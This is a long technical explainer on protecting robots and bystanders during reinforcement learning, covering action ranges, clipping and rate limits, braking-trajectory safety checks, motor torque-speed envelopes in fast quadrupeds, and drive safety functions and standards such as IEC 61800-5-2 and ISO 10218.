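# Fixed actuator limits and reward penalties for safe robot learning, and the choice between tight and loose limits

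## How a learned controller moves a joint and where a limit can act

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. In robotics, the controller is usually a neural network, called the policy, that takes in the robot's sensor readings and outputs its next command. Engineers use reinforcement learning for walking, grasping and other movements that are hard to program by hand. They commonly train in simulation first because learning takes a great many attempts, during which a real robot could break or injure people nearby.

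Engineers guard against this in two main ways. They can set a fixed limit, such as a maximum joint speed or torque, that software or electronics enforces regardless of the policy's output. Or they can add a penalty term that lowers the policy's score during training each time the robot moves in an unwanted way, so that the policy learns to avoid such motion. The two methods act at different points between the network and the motor, and much of the argument over them is about that difference.

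### Trial and error on a machine that can break

At each step, the robot's state includes its joint angles, joint velocities and the tilt of its body. The policy maps that state to an action, a short list of numbers, often one target angle per joint. The robot moves, and the training program computes a reward, a single number that scores the result. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the common form of this reward as a weighted sum, with positive terms for the task, such as matching a commanded walking speed, and negative terms for behavior such as high joint acceleration.

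The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the discounted sum of all rewards to come:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, used γ = 0.9962 for a small walking robot that acts every 0.033 seconds. At that setting a reward loses half its weight about 182 steps ahead, or six seconds, which is long enough for a fall to count against the stumble that led to it. Gear wear that builds up over several hours is far outside this time span, and it has no effect on the discounted sum of rewards unless the engineer adds a term that stands in for it.

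The algorithm can learn only about actions the robot has tried, so it explores by varying the actions at random during training. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Raffin, Kober and Stulp, 2020) describes and then criticises the standard method, which adds a new Gaussian random number to every action at every step. Consecutive commands can then differ sharply, and the robot shakes. *Fade to...Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026) still treats this noise as the default and measures its effect on a simulated arm driven by noise alone. The gripper strayed an average of 24.5 cm from its starting point. With noise that drifts slowly from one step to the next, it strayed 61.4 cm, and the jerkiness of the commands fell to about a twentieth. Over full training runs, the smoother noise cut jerk to roughly a third with no significant loss in final success. At least in simulation, then,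 some of the harm from exploration can be avoided without any limit or penalty.

Random motions early in learning can quickly damage a robot's hardware. Meijdam (2013), in *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions*, studied LEO, a two-legged robot at Delft University of Technology. LEO could walk for more than eight hours under a pre-programmed controller, but its gearboxes failed after five minutes of the random motions of early learning. Meijdam traced the difference to backlash, the small slack between gear teeth. Each time the torque changes sign, the motor speeds up across the slack and strikes the teeth on the other side. In his model, with the values of his test rig, the peak load on the teeth is roughly twice the torque the motor supplies, and higher still for a heavy limb. Higher stress also shortens the gear's fatigue life disproportionately. On the curve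 he fitted for the gear's aluminium, halving the stress allows about fourteen times as many cycles before failure.

Falls are the other large problem. Meijdam reports that LEO fell about 5,000 times before it learned a stable gait. In *Grow Your Limits*, Smith, Cao and Levine (2023) trained a commercial four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, entirely in the real world. They found that each fall wasted five to ten seconds, in addition to the physical damage. They also warn that large jumps in the target angle cause large torques, which wear the robot down even when it doesn't fall.

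### From the policy's output to the joint

On the Go1 in that experiment, the policy outputs a target angle for each of twelve joints 20 times a second. The designer sets the action range, the interval in which those targets may lie, and usually centres it on a standing pose. A filter smooths the targets, and software interpolates between them 500 times a second. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller then compares each target with the measured joint angle and computes a torque. The motor drive, the electronics that power the motor, produces that torque by regulating current. Sensors measure the new angle and velocity, and the inner loop repeats.

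The policy updates less often than the PD controller. Ha and colleagues give typical rates of 50 updates a second for a policy of this kind and 1,000 for the torque, so the PD controller computes the torque about twenty times for each policy output. If a foot hits a kerb between policy updates, the torque changes before the policy can respond.

A fixed limit can act at any stage of this chain:

| Stage | What it passes on | Fixed limit that can act there |
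|---|---|---|
| Policy output | One number per joint | Action range |
| Scaling and smoothing | Target angle | Bound on the target, or on how fast it may change |
| PD controller | Requested torque | Clipping at a maximum torque |
| Motor drive | Current | Current cap in the electronics |
| Joint | Motion | Mechanical end stop |

Some limits at the second stage also involve predicting whether the robot could still brake in time. The table has no row for the reward because nothing in the chain computes it after training.

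### Why an action range is a rough torque limit

The PD controller follows a short formula:

torque = kp × (target − angle) − kd × velocity

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward the target, and the second like a damper that resists movement. Smith and colleagues used kp = 20 and kd = 1. For a joint at rest 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) from its target, the formula gives 20 × 0.3 = 6 newton-metres (Nm). If the target is 1.0 radian away, it gives 20 Nm. Narrowing the action range therefore also lowers the torque that the policy can command.

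Designers use this link to scale a controller's actions. *HumanX* (2026), a system that teaches humanoid robots from human videos, scales each joint's action by a quarter of its torque limit divided by kp. For a joint with kp = 20 and a torque limit of 24 Nm, the scale is 0.3 radians, so an output of 1 moves the target by 0.3 radians. If the joint is at rest at its default angle, this produces a quarter of the torque limit.

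The action range only loosely determines the torque, though, because it limits how far the target can be from the standing pose, while the torque depends on how far the target is from the joint's current position. Suppose the range is 0.3 radians either side of the standing pose. A joint at one end of the range must move 0.6 radians to reach a target at the other end, so it gets 12 Nm. Velocity also changes the torque. With the target 0.3 radians away, a joint swinging toward it at 4 radians per second gets 6 − 4 = 2 Nm, and one swinging away at the same speed gets 6 + 4 = 10 Nm. Outside loads can also raise the torque. If the robot lands hard and the ground forces the joint another 0.5 radians from its target, the distance becomes 0.8 radians and the torque 16 Nm, even though the policy's output has not changed.

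A designer who wants a strict limit on motor torque has to apply it after the PD formula. *Reinforcement Learning and Control of a Lower Extremity Exoskeleton for Squat Assistance* (2021) does this for a wearable robot, computing the PD torque and then replacing any value beyond a fixed maximum with that maximum. This limits only the motor's torque, so the shock of a landing still passes through the gears from the output side.

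The spring also explains why a narrow range limits a robot's strength as well as its reach. A joint that must hold up a steady load of 4 Nm comes to rest 0.2 radians short of its target, because only that gap produces the torque. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the arrangement to elastic strings and treats the target as an intermediate control variable that the joint is not expected to reach. To push off hard, a policy has to set the target well past the intended angle. An action range that covers every posture of a brisk gait may therefore still be too narrow to produce the torque the gait requires.

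### What each kind of limit protects

A velocity limit bounds the energy of an impact. A limb's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so at half the speed it hits a table, a person or the joint's own end stop with a quarter of the energy. An acceleration limit bounds the inertial load on the gears, the links and whatever the hand is carrying. A torque limit protects the gear teeth and the motor windings, which heat up with current, and bounds how hard the robot can press on something.

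Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and limiting it protects against vibration and the hammering of gear teeth. Meijdam treated limiting jerk as nearly equivalent to limiting the change in torque. In his simulations of LEO, limiting the change in torque raised the predicted time between gear failures 108-fold, to almost eleven hours.

None of these limits can replace the others. A joint pushing against a wall has zero velocity, acceleration and jerk, yet its torque may be at the maximum. An arm coasting at full speed needs very little torque and can still break a wrist. Raffin and colleagues had a similar problem with a robot neck moved by four tendons. For safety, their set-up clipped tendon forces to between 10 and 40 newtons and let each action change a force by at most 5 newtons. At 30 actions a second, a command could still cross the whole range in a fifth of a second. The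 ceiling on force did not protect the tendons from damage caused by frequent changes in force. The team had to cut short the run that used standard exploration noise because the tendons were rubbing against their bearings and would have snapped.

### Enforcement in training and at run time

A trained policy runs by passing sensor readings through its network, which outputs commands for the joints. Ha and colleagues describe this as a simple forward pass, which is why it is fast enough for a walking robot. A reward penalty acts only during training, when it shapes the network's weights. If the robot later steps on ice and lands in a state unlike any in its training, the policy may output a violent command, and the penalty can't reduce it. A fixed limit between the network and the joint still applies to that command, as it does to any other.

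The term "learned penalty" can mislead because the policy learns to avoid the penalty, but an engineer usually chooses the penalty's weight by hand. Ha and colleagues note that there are no general rules for defining the reward's components.

When a robot learns on its own hardware, as the Go1 did, the penalty is active while the real robot moves. But it works through later updates to the policy, so the robot has to make a bad movement before it can learn anything from the penalty. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an explainer by researchers in the field, likewise says that methods that build safety constraints into the learning process often slow learning and cannot ensure safety throughout it. The researchers prefer to reshape the set of available actions so that each one is safe from the first step. They concede that small violations remain, since a digital controller acts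 at intervals, and that safety at every step does not guarantee safety in the long run.

Fixed limits can also be active during training, and generally should be if they will be active afterwards. A policy trained without a torque limit learns to use torques that will be unavailable once the limit applies. But when a limit clips an action during training, the robot executes a different action from the one the policy output, and learning algorithms differ in how they handle this mismatch.

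### Tight and loose limits

A tight limit is set well below the hardware's maximum, and a loose one is set close to it. A limit is too tight if it prevents motion the task needs, and too loose if it allows harmful motion.

Experiments on the Go1 showed both errors. With a narrow fixed action range, the robot very quickly learned to walk, but its average speed levelled off at 0.44 metres per second. With a range that could widen during training, it reached 0.62 metres per second. When Smith and colleagues removed the restriction, the robot moved so aggressively that they could not collect even a small amount of data.

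Tightening a limit does not always trade performance for safety. Koryakovskiy and colleagues simulated the robot LEO under a rule that let each motor voltage, which had seven possible levels, stay the same or move by one level. Gear fatigue dropped dramatically, but the robot fell about two and a half times as often as it did with no such rule and no added randomness. They hypothesise that catching a fall may take a sudden reversal of torque, which the rule forbids. When they allowed changes of two levels, the robot fell less often, but the predicted life of the gears under the finished policy dropped to less than a quarter of what it had been under the one-level rule.

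## Fixed limits on commands: clipping, rescaling and looking ahead

The simplest fixed limit in software is a single line of code that restricts one number at one moment. The most complex predicts the robot's motion until it stops, because a command can be within every limit now and still make it impossible for the robot to stay within them a moment later.

### Clipping and rescaling

Clipping replaces a value outside the allowed range with the nearest value inside it. If a joint's target angle may be at most 0.3 radians (rad) either side of the standing pose, outputs of 0.35 and 0.9 both become 0.3. A robot that explores with Gaussian noise needs a step like this because the noise has no largest value. Clipping leaves values inside the range unchanged, so an engineer can add it to a finished controller without altering the robot's ordinary movements. But outputs of 0.35 and 0.9 produce the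 same motion, so a reward based only on the motion can't favor one over the other during training.

Rescaling fits all possible outputs into the range instead of cutting off those outside it. A common tool is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1:

target = centre + half-width × tanh(output)

With a half-width of 0.3 rad, outputs of 1, 2 and 3 move the target by 0.228, 0.289 and 0.299 rad. A larger output always gives a larger target, but the response flattens toward the ends of the range, so a policy working there needs a large change in output to move the joint slightly.

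A fixed limit on a command bounds only the commanded quantity. Kiemel (2024), in *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this leaves that quantity's rate of change unbounded. If the software holds each target angle constant until the next decision, the target jumps at every decision, which implies an unlimited velocity. If the policy outputs velocities instead, they stay within their range but still jump, so the acceleration is unbounded. The angle also needs separate protection, since a joint that moves at an allowed speed for long enough will reach its end stop. In practice, jumps usually stop mattering only at the level of jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. A policy could therefore output a jerk for each joint, but the designer would then have to work out which jerks keep the position, velocity and acceleration within their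 limits.

### Limits on change and on torque

A rate limiter restricts how far a command may move from its previous value:

new command = previous command + clipped change

To limit how fast a target angle changes to 2 rad/s on a robot whose policy runs 20 times a second, the designer clips each change to 0.1 rad. A jump of 0.6 rad then takes six decisions, or 0.3 seconds. With the Go1's position gain of 20, the spring term of the PD controller changes by at most 2 Nm per decision instead of jumping by 12 Nm. When the robot trips, its leg also gets the full command 0.3 seconds late. Koryakovskiy and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for LEO's extra falls under the one-level voltage rule.

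Clipping the torque after the PD formula (saturation), as the squat-assistance exoskeleton does, affects the damping as well as the peak torque. With the Go1's gains and a target 1.5 rad away, the formula gives 30 Nm for a joint at rest and 26 Nm for a joint already moving toward the target at 4 rad/s. A 12 Nm limit clips both to 12 Nm, so at that speed the damping term has no effect on the motor until the joint is within 0.8 rad of its target. The limit also caps how hard the motor can brake, and a fast joint near its end stop may need more braking than the limit allows.

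### Why a check of the present step fails

Consider a joint 0.5 rad from its end stop, moving toward it at 3 rad/s, with a maximum deceleration of 6 rad/s². Its position is legal. If the velocity limit is 4 rad/s, its speed is legal too. Its braking distance is

speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75 rad

The joint needs 0.75 rad to stop but has only 0.5 rad left, so even if it brakes fully now, it will hit the end stop at about 1.7 rad/s. It needed to start braking earlier, when every value was still within its limit.

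Checking the joint's next position as well doesn't solve the problem. If the robot chooses a command ten times a second and the joint holds its speed in between, the joint will be 0.2 rad from the stop at the next decision. That is still inside the permitted range, so the check passes, even though the joint will be closer to the stop and moving just as fast.

A working speed limit has to depend on the joint's distance from the stop. If full braking at 6 rad/s² begins at once, the highest safe speed at 0.5 rad from the stop is the square root of 2 × 6 × 0.5, or about 2.45 rad/s. At 0.2 rad it is 1.55 rad/s. If the joint keeps its speed for another 0.1 seconds until the next decision, the safe speed at 0.5 rad drops to about 1.92 rad/s. A jerk limit also lowers the safe speed. With a limit of 60 rad/s³, the deceleration takes 0.1 seconds to build up to 6 rad/s², so the safe speed at 0.5 rad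 is about 2.17 rad/s even if the joint starts braking immediately. It is lower still if the deceleration must also fade out smoothly before the joint stops. A designer who adds a jerk limit to protect the gears without recalculating the other limits can therefore cause the joint to hit the end stop.

Some systems use projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest action in the safe set. When the joint is moving at 3 rad/s and is 0.5 rad from the stop, the safe set is empty, so the software has to keep the joint from reaching such states. Kiemel notes that conflicts between constraints are hard to avoid with methods that correct actions through constrained optimisation.

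### Computing which accelerations leave a way out

In *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020), Jonas Kiemel and Torsten Kröger limit each joint's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. They use the braking calculation to map the policy network's outputs to accelerations that the joint can safely execute. Kiemel's thesis gives the full calculation.

The network makes a decision every Δt seconds. Between decisions the jerk is constant, so the acceleration changes linearly from its current value, a, to its value at the next decision, a′. Once the software has chosen a′, integration gives the joint's velocity and position over the whole interval. The task is therefore to find, for each joint, the lowest and highest a′ from which the joint can continue without ever breaking a bound.

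To find the highest allowed value, the software computes one ceiling from each of the four bounds. For example, a joint that receives a new command every 0.1 seconds might be moving at 1.5 rad/s and accelerating at 2 rad/s², far from its end stops. Its limits are 2 rad/s for velocity, 10 rad/s² for acceleration and 60 rad/s³ for jerk.

| Bound | Ceiling on the acceleration at the next decision | Value in the example |
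|---|---|---|
| Jerk | Current acceleration plus maximum jerk × Δt | 8 rad/s² |
| Acceleration | The acceleration limit itself | 10 rad/s² |
| Velocity | Highest value from which acceleration can fall to zero by the time the joint reaches its top speed | 4.55 rad/s² |
| Position | Highest value from which the joint can come to rest at its position limit | Far above the others |

The smallest ceiling applies, because any higher acceleration would break at least one bound. Here the smallest is the velocity ceiling, 4.55 rad/s². The acceleration limit alone would have allowed more than twice as much.

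The velocity ceiling comes from adding up the speed that the joint will still gain. It gains some before the next decision, and some more afterwards while its acceleration falls to zero at the maximum jerk, j. The total must equal the speed that remains:

(a + a′) × Δt ÷ 2 + a′² ÷ (2j) = top speed − current speed

With the example's numbers, the equation becomes 0.05 × (2 + a′) + a′² ÷ 120 = 0.5, and its positive solution is 4.55. A separate formula applies when a joint will reach its top speed before the next decision.

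The position ceiling is calculated as in the braking example, except that braking must now respect limits on jerk and acceleration. After the next decision, the acceleration falls at the maximum permitted jerk until it reaches its lowest permitted value. It stays there until the joint stops exactly at the position limit. The ideal moment to stop lowering the acceleration usually lies between two decisions, but the jerk may change only at a decision, so the software moves this switch to the next decision and solves the equations again. It then shifts the time of arrival at the position limit in the same way, which isn't needed for safety but reduces oscillation when a joint works close to its limit. Other starting states require different braking profiles, so the full method has to distinguish many cases.

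A mirrored calculation gives four floors for the lowest acceleration, and the largest of these wins. In the example it is the jerk floor, 2 − 6 = −4 rad/s². The joint may therefore choose any acceleration between −4 and 4.55 rad/s², and a linear formula places the network's output, u, which lies between −1 and 1, in that range:

a′ = lowest + (1 + u) ÷ 2 × (highest − lowest)

An output of −1 gives −4 rad/s², an output of 1 gives 4.55, and an output of 0.5 gives about 2.41. At the next decision the software computes a new range from the new state.

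The method works because a motion that always stays the same fraction of the way between two legal motions is also legal. Suppose the lowest and highest accelerations each begin a motion that stays within the bounds indefinitely. An acceleration three quarters of the way from the lowest to the highest then begins one too, because the joint can stay three quarters of the way between those two motions. At least one legal continuation therefore exists after the first step, and the same argument applies at every later step. In the extreme case, the range shrinks to a single value, and the joint follows it whatever the network's output.

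This method rescales outputs to a range that changes with the state. Unlike clipping, it wastes no outputs, and the same bounds apply to a random policy at the start of training and to a fully trained one. However, the effect of an output depends on the state. An output of 1 makes the example joint speed up, but near an end stop it may cause hard braking. The network's inputs therefore include each joint's commanded position, velocity and acceleration.

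Motion libraries for industrial robots, such as Reflexxes, could already compute the fastest path within the robot's limits to a chosen combination of position, velocity and acceleration. Kiemel gives three reasons why a learned policy cannot easily use them directly. First, the time needed to reach the chosen state varies, while reinforcement learning usually assumes equal time steps. Second, the policy would need three outputs per joint instead of one. Third, a small change in the chosen state can produce a very different path, which makes learning harder.

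In simulation, a seven-joint KUKA iiwa industrial arm trained with the moving range came close to the highest average joint speed its limits allow and broke none of them, unlike policies restrained only by reward penalties. Kiemel also used the method to control 30 joints of a two-legged humanoid at once. Adding joints doesn't make the calculation more complicated, because each joint's range depends only on that joint's own motion.

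### A braking trajectory for collisions and torque

Limiting each joint independently is also the method's main weakness. Two arms can collide while every joint is within its range. Separate joint ranges also can't bound the torque at a shoulder, because it depends on how the elbow is bent, how fast the other joints are moving and what the hand is touching.

Kiemel and Kröger (2022), in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, deal with this by making sure that the robot always has a tested way to stop. At each decision the software does the following:

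1. It converts the network's output to a legal acceleration for each joint, as before.
2. It extends the resulting motion with a braking trajectory that brings every joint to rest.
3. It runs the whole sequence in a physics simulator and checks for collisions and excessive torque.
4. If the simulation shows no violation, the robot executes the network's motion. Otherwise, it executes the braking motion that the software computed and tested at an earlier decision.

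The robot starts at rest in a safe position. It moves only when the software has found a safe way to stop again, and each later motion has to pass the same test. If a motion fails, the robot loses some progress but always has a safe command to follow. The software does this one decision ahead, so the result is ready when the robot needs it.

In the torque trials, Kiemel and Kröger cut the maximum torque of simulated KUKA arms to 40% below the manufacturer's values, so that violations would be frequent. Each arm had to touch as many target points as it could in eight seconds. Without the torque check, a single arm exceeded a torque limit in 52.3% of 900 trials, and a pair of arms in 84.3%. With the check, neither did in any trial. The check reduced the number of targets touched per trial from 8.90 to 8.20 for the single arm, a loss of 8%, and from 8.43 to 6.18 for the pair, a loss of 27%.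 The networks had trained without the check, so part of that loss may have occurred because they had learned to use torques that the check ruled out.

ARMAR-6, a two-armed humanoid with a stable base, touched 18.57 targets per simulated trial when it trained and ran without a collision check, but it collided in 64.8% of trials. Adding the check after training eliminated the collisions but lowered the score to 14.86. Training with the check active raised the score to 16.08. Computing the reward from the planned positions, which removed the delay of the joint controllers, raised it further to 17.60, only 5% below the score without a check. Policies trained with the check also triggered it less often. It replaced 23% of decisions for the network trained without it and 7% for the best of the networks trained with it.

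Crowded workspaces leave less room for such recovery. With three KUKA arms around a table, each with its own target, braking still replaced 17.2% of a trained policy's decisions. Kiemel and Kröger also simulated a four-armed version of ARMAR-6. Given one target at a time, it learned to stretch two arms out of the way and work with the other two.

Kiemel and Kröger also ran the method on a real KUKA arm. After training, they turned a monitor in front of the arm so that it blocked a target, and the arm braked before touching the monitor. The network had never trained with the monitor in that orientation, and it was the simulator's model of the scene that prevented the collision.

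### What the guarantee assumes

Both methods guarantee that the commanded motion stays within the limits, but the actual motion does so only if the joints follow their commands closely. In the earlier example, the safe speed of 2.45 rad/s at 0.5 rad from the end stop assumed that the joint could decelerate at 6 rad/s². If a heavy load reduces this to 5 rad/s², the joint needs 0.6 rad to stop and hits the end stop at about 1 rad/s.

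A safety margin can absorb some of this error. In their collision trials, Kiemel and Kröger set a safety distance of 1.0 cm between parts that might collide. In the ARMAR-6 trials with a separate target for each arm, the trained robot's parts came within 0.21 cm of each other, so small errors had used up almost four fifths of the margin. This happened partly because the software checked planned positions, which the joints did not follow perfectly, and partly because it checked distances only 100 times a second. Torque has no equivalent of a safety distance, but a designer can test against limits somewhat below the manufacturer's.

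The braking method also needs an accurate model of the robot and of every obstacle. Kiemel's thesis adds that the surroundings must be predictable, the simulation must reach far enough ahead, and the robot must start in a safe state. The simulation can easily reach far enough ahead for an arm on a fixed base, because it can end once the arm has stopped. Braking is not enough when a person is walking toward the arm, because they can still collide after it stops. For moving obstacles, Kiemel trained a second policy to evade them and a network to estimate the risk of each command. This reduced collisions but could not guarantee that none would occur.

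A two-legged robot can fall after all its joints have stopped, and will fall if they stop in mid-stride while it is running, so freezing the joints is not a safe fallback. The moving range of accelerations can still protect the joints, but Kiemel suggests that a walking robot would need a backup policy that actively keeps its balance.

Computing time is another limit. On a desktop processor, the checks for an eight-second motion of one KUKA arm took at most 1.59 seconds including the network's own calculations, compared with 0.57 seconds without them. The time rose to 4.23 seconds for ARMAR-6 and 12.88 seconds for the four-armed version. The last figure is longer than the motion itself, so the four-armed version could not run the full checks live at those settings.

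### The torque-speed envelope

The braking examples treat the maximum deceleration as a constant. Standard robot description files similarly list one maximum torque and one maximum speed for each joint. Together, these limits imply that the motor can deliver its full torque at its full speed, which no electric motor can do.

A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply. The faster it turns, the less voltage is left to drive current through the windings, and it is the current that produces torque. Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, describe the resulting torque-speed envelope with two conditions:

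−V ≤ (R ÷ Kt) × torque + speed ÷ Kv ≤ V

−peak torque ≤ torque ≤ peak torque

V is the supply voltage and R is the resistance of the windings. Kt is the motor's torque per unit of current, and Kv is its speed per volt. The peak torque is a recommended ceiling, while the voltage condition is a physical limit.

An illustrative motor has a 48-volt supply, a resistance of 0.2 ohms, a Kt of 0.1 Nm per ampere, a Kv of 10 rad/s per volt and a peak torque of 12 Nm. It can deliver the full 12 Nm up to 240 rad/s. Above that speed, the voltage condition limits the torque, which falls linearly to 6 Nm at 360 rad/s and zero at 480 rad/s. A rectangular limit with the same maximum torque and speed would allow 12 Nm at every speed up to 480 rad/s, and a quarter of the rectangle's area would be combinations of torque and speed that the motor can't produce.

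During braking, the voltage that the motor generates helps to drive the current, so at 360 rad/s the same motor can brake with the full 12 Nm but push with only 6 Nm. A designer who measured only how hard the motor can push would underestimate how quickly it can stop.

The envelope applies to the motor, which drives the joint through a gearbox. In KAIST Hound, the four-legged robot that Shin and colleagues built at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, the knee motor's speed depends on how both the hip and the knee move. Their software converts each joint's torque and speed to values at the motor, clips the torque to the envelope and converts it back. A fixed limit on knee speed would be inaccurate because the same knee speed can put the motor at different points in its envelope.

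### Torque that exists only in simulation

If the envelope in the simulator is too loose, the policy can learn a fast gait that depends on torque the real motor cannot deliver. The error does not show up in training, but on the real robot the motor falls short when the leg needs the most torque.

Shin and colleagues tested this by training two policies for Hound, a 45 kg robot, one with the envelope and one without it. Both reached 6.5 m/s in simulation. On a treadmill, the policy trained with the envelope also reached 6.5 m/s, but the other reached only 4.5 m/s and fell at 5 m/s, because from 4 m/s its gait relied on torque outside the envelope. Below 3 m/s, even the policy trained without the envelope stayed inside it, and enforcing it made no difference.

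A lighter foot and a reward for a symmetrical gait also made Hound faster. It reached 5.5 m/s without the new foot and 6.0 m/s without the gait reward, so removing the envelope reduced its speed more than removing either of these. On an athletics track, Hound reached 5.9 m/s and completed 100 metres in 19.87 seconds, and it did not fall in any of nine attempts. Its treadmill speed was a record at the time for an electrically powered legged robot, slightly above the 6.4 m/s reached by MIT's Cheetah 2.

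The envelope also changed the commands that the policy learned to give. Clipping alone doesn't discourage a policy from commanding impossible torque, because it only discards the excess. But Hound's reward also penalized abrupt changes of output. A sudden, excessive command incurred this penalty without producing any additional torque, so during training the share of commands outside the envelope settled at a lower level than without clipping.

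By September 2026, robots had run much faster than Hound. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg four-legged robot, ran at 13.2 m/s on a treadmill. Outdoors on concrete, it peaked at 11.65 m/s and covered 100 metres in 11.67 seconds. To the knowledge of Tao and colleagues, these are world records for four-legged robots. On the treadmill, side tethers kept the robot from drifting and an overhead tether would have caught it if it fell. Tao and colleagues state that the tethers did not push or support the robot and were slack at top speed.

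At such speeds the envelope in Hound's simulator is itself too loose. It leaves out a second voltage, which arises when a motor turns quickly under load. This voltage produces no torque but uses up part of the supply. BlackPanther2's simulator includes it:

(N × ω × L × i)² + (R × i + N × ω × ψ)² ≤ (0.95 × V ÷ √3)²

ω is the motor's speed, i the current that produces torque, N the number of magnetic pole pairs, L the inductance of the windings and ψ the strength of the magnets' field. The factor 0.95 is a safety margin. The first term is the additional voltage, which is zero at standstill and grows with both speed and current, so the true envelope curves inward where the simpler one is a straight line. The model also reduces the torque at high currents, because the motor's iron core saturates and each extra ampere adds less torque than the last.

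Tao and colleagues compared the envelopes by training a policy with each and testing it in a second, more realistic simulator:

| Envelope during training | Top speed in the test simulator | Body rocking, relative to the refined envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 11.0 m/s | 1.21 |
| Simple motor formula | 11.7 m/s | 1.07 |
| Refined formula | 12.4 m/s | 1.00 |

Each step toward the real motor made the training limit tighter at high speed and the robot faster by 0.7 m/s. These limits forbid only what the motor could not do anyway, which explains why tightening them did not cause the loss of speed expected from a trade-off between safety and performance. The speed gains come from simulation, so Hound's treadmill trials remain the more direct evidence that the envelope matters on hardware. Hardware tests of BlackPanther2 do offer support, because the torques and speeds measured outdoors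 closely matched the simulated ones, even near the edge of the envelope.

An accurate envelope describes what the motor can do, but a leg operating at its edge can still break a gear or injure a bystander. Designers have to choose separate limits inside the envelope to protect the gearbox or people nearby.

BlackPanther2 also needed a limit on the running speed that the policy is told to reach. During training, each new speed command had to lie within 1 m/s of the robot's current speed. When Tao and colleagues drew commands at random from the whole range, the top speed in the test simulator fell from 12.4 to 11.0 m/s and the body rocked 45% more. They also tried a fixed limit on the commanded acceleration, between 2 and 4 m/s², but training became unstable and the policy collapsed, so they could not record a top speed. The fixed limit did not adjust to what the robot could manage at a given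 speed. With the limit tied to the robot's current speed, the policy learned to accelerate gently from a standstill, harder at middling speeds and gently again near the top, where the motors had little torque left.

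## Limits enforced by motor drives and required by safety standards

Clipping and braking checks usually run in software alongside the policy, so one crash or programming error can both corrupt a command and disable the limit on it. Many industrial machines also have limits in the motor drive, which measures what the motor is doing and can cut its power regardless of the command it receives. Robot safety standards rely on such limits, which engineers can test separately from the motion-planning software.

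### Stopping a motor and monitoring it

The International Electrotechnical Commission, or IEC (2016), defines the safety functions of adjustable-speed drives in the standard IEC 61800-5-2. Three of them stop the motor. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, matches them to the three stop categories in the general standard for electrical equipment on machines:

| Function | Stop category | What the drive does | State afterwards |
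|---|---|---|---|
| Safe torque off | 0 | Blocks the power that produces torque | The motor coasts and can neither push nor brake |
| Safe stop 1 | 1 | Brakes the motor, then applies safe torque off | At rest, without torque |
| Safe stop 2 | 2 | Brakes the motor, then monitors that it stays still | At rest, still powered |

Safe torque off prevents the motor from braking as well as from driving the load. Schneider Electric, which makes such drives, warns that the motor coasts down and that a vertical axis or a load under an outside force may need a separate brake. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* so describes the function as a way to prevent an unintended start-up, not to stop a moving motor. Safe stop 1 is the usual choice for a machine in motion. In one version, the drive checks the deceleration against a braking ramp, and in another it waits a set time before removing the torque.

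Other functions compare a measurement with a limit. Safely limited speed, safely limited acceleration and safely limited torque do this for the motor's speed, acceleration and torque, and a drive can estimate the torque from the current. When the value exceeds the limit, the drive starts a reaction, typically one of the three stops. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* also lists a monitoring-only variant of most of these functions, which reports the violation but triggers no reaction, so something else must stop the robot.

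In a typical drive, the safely limited speed function stops the machine if the ordinary controller fails to keep the motor below the speed limit. Clipping instead reduces an excessive command and lets the robot keep working. Designers can combine the two, for example by clipping speed commands at 0.9 rad/s and setting the drive to trip at 1.0 rad/s. The policy can then output any speed command without interrupting the work. If both limits were 1.0 rad/s, every small overshoot would stop the robot.

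A monitored limit also acts only after the motor has exceeded it. Suppose the limit is 1 rad/s, a fault accelerates the joint at 20 rad/s², and the drive needs 20 milliseconds to detect the violation and react. The joint reaches 1.4 rad/s before braking starts, with almost twice the kinetic energy it had at the limit. The limit therefore has to be low enough that this higher speed is also harmless.

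### Position, speed and torque limits on a collaborative arm

Some light robot arms work next to people in factories with no fence between them. Hyundai Robotics' *Joint limit functions* describes three settings for such an arm, which limit each joint's position, speed and torque. The torque limit reduces the force and pressure on an operator in a collision. Hyundai Robotics tells users to carry out a risk assessment before choosing the limits and to protect the settings with a password.

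DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, calls for the same three kinds of monitoring and explains why an arm normally needs all of them. The arm keeps moving while torque or force monitoring reacts, so its speed needs a limit as well. Position monitoring keeps the arm away from places where it could hit someone's head or neck.

A torque limit that protects the motor may be far too high to protect a person. If a motor and its gearbox can deliver 100 Nm indefinitely without damage, the arm can press with 200 newtons (N) half a metre from the joint. Robotiq, a maker of robot grippers, gives 140 N as the maximum advised force for contact with a finger, which would require a limit of 70 Nm at that distance. If a limit meant to protect people fails, the result can be a crushed hand rather than a broken motor. The two kinds of limit can also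 conflict, since a drive that shuts down to protect an overheating motor may drop a load on someone.

### Why the application determines the limits

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) revised it in February 2025, and Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) calls this the first major revision since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot as it leaves the manufacturer. It includes clauses on speed monitoring, limits on stopping time and distance, and power and force limiting, the method that DGUV's guidance describes. It also divides robots into two classes and prescribes a test of the maximum force that Class I robots can exert.

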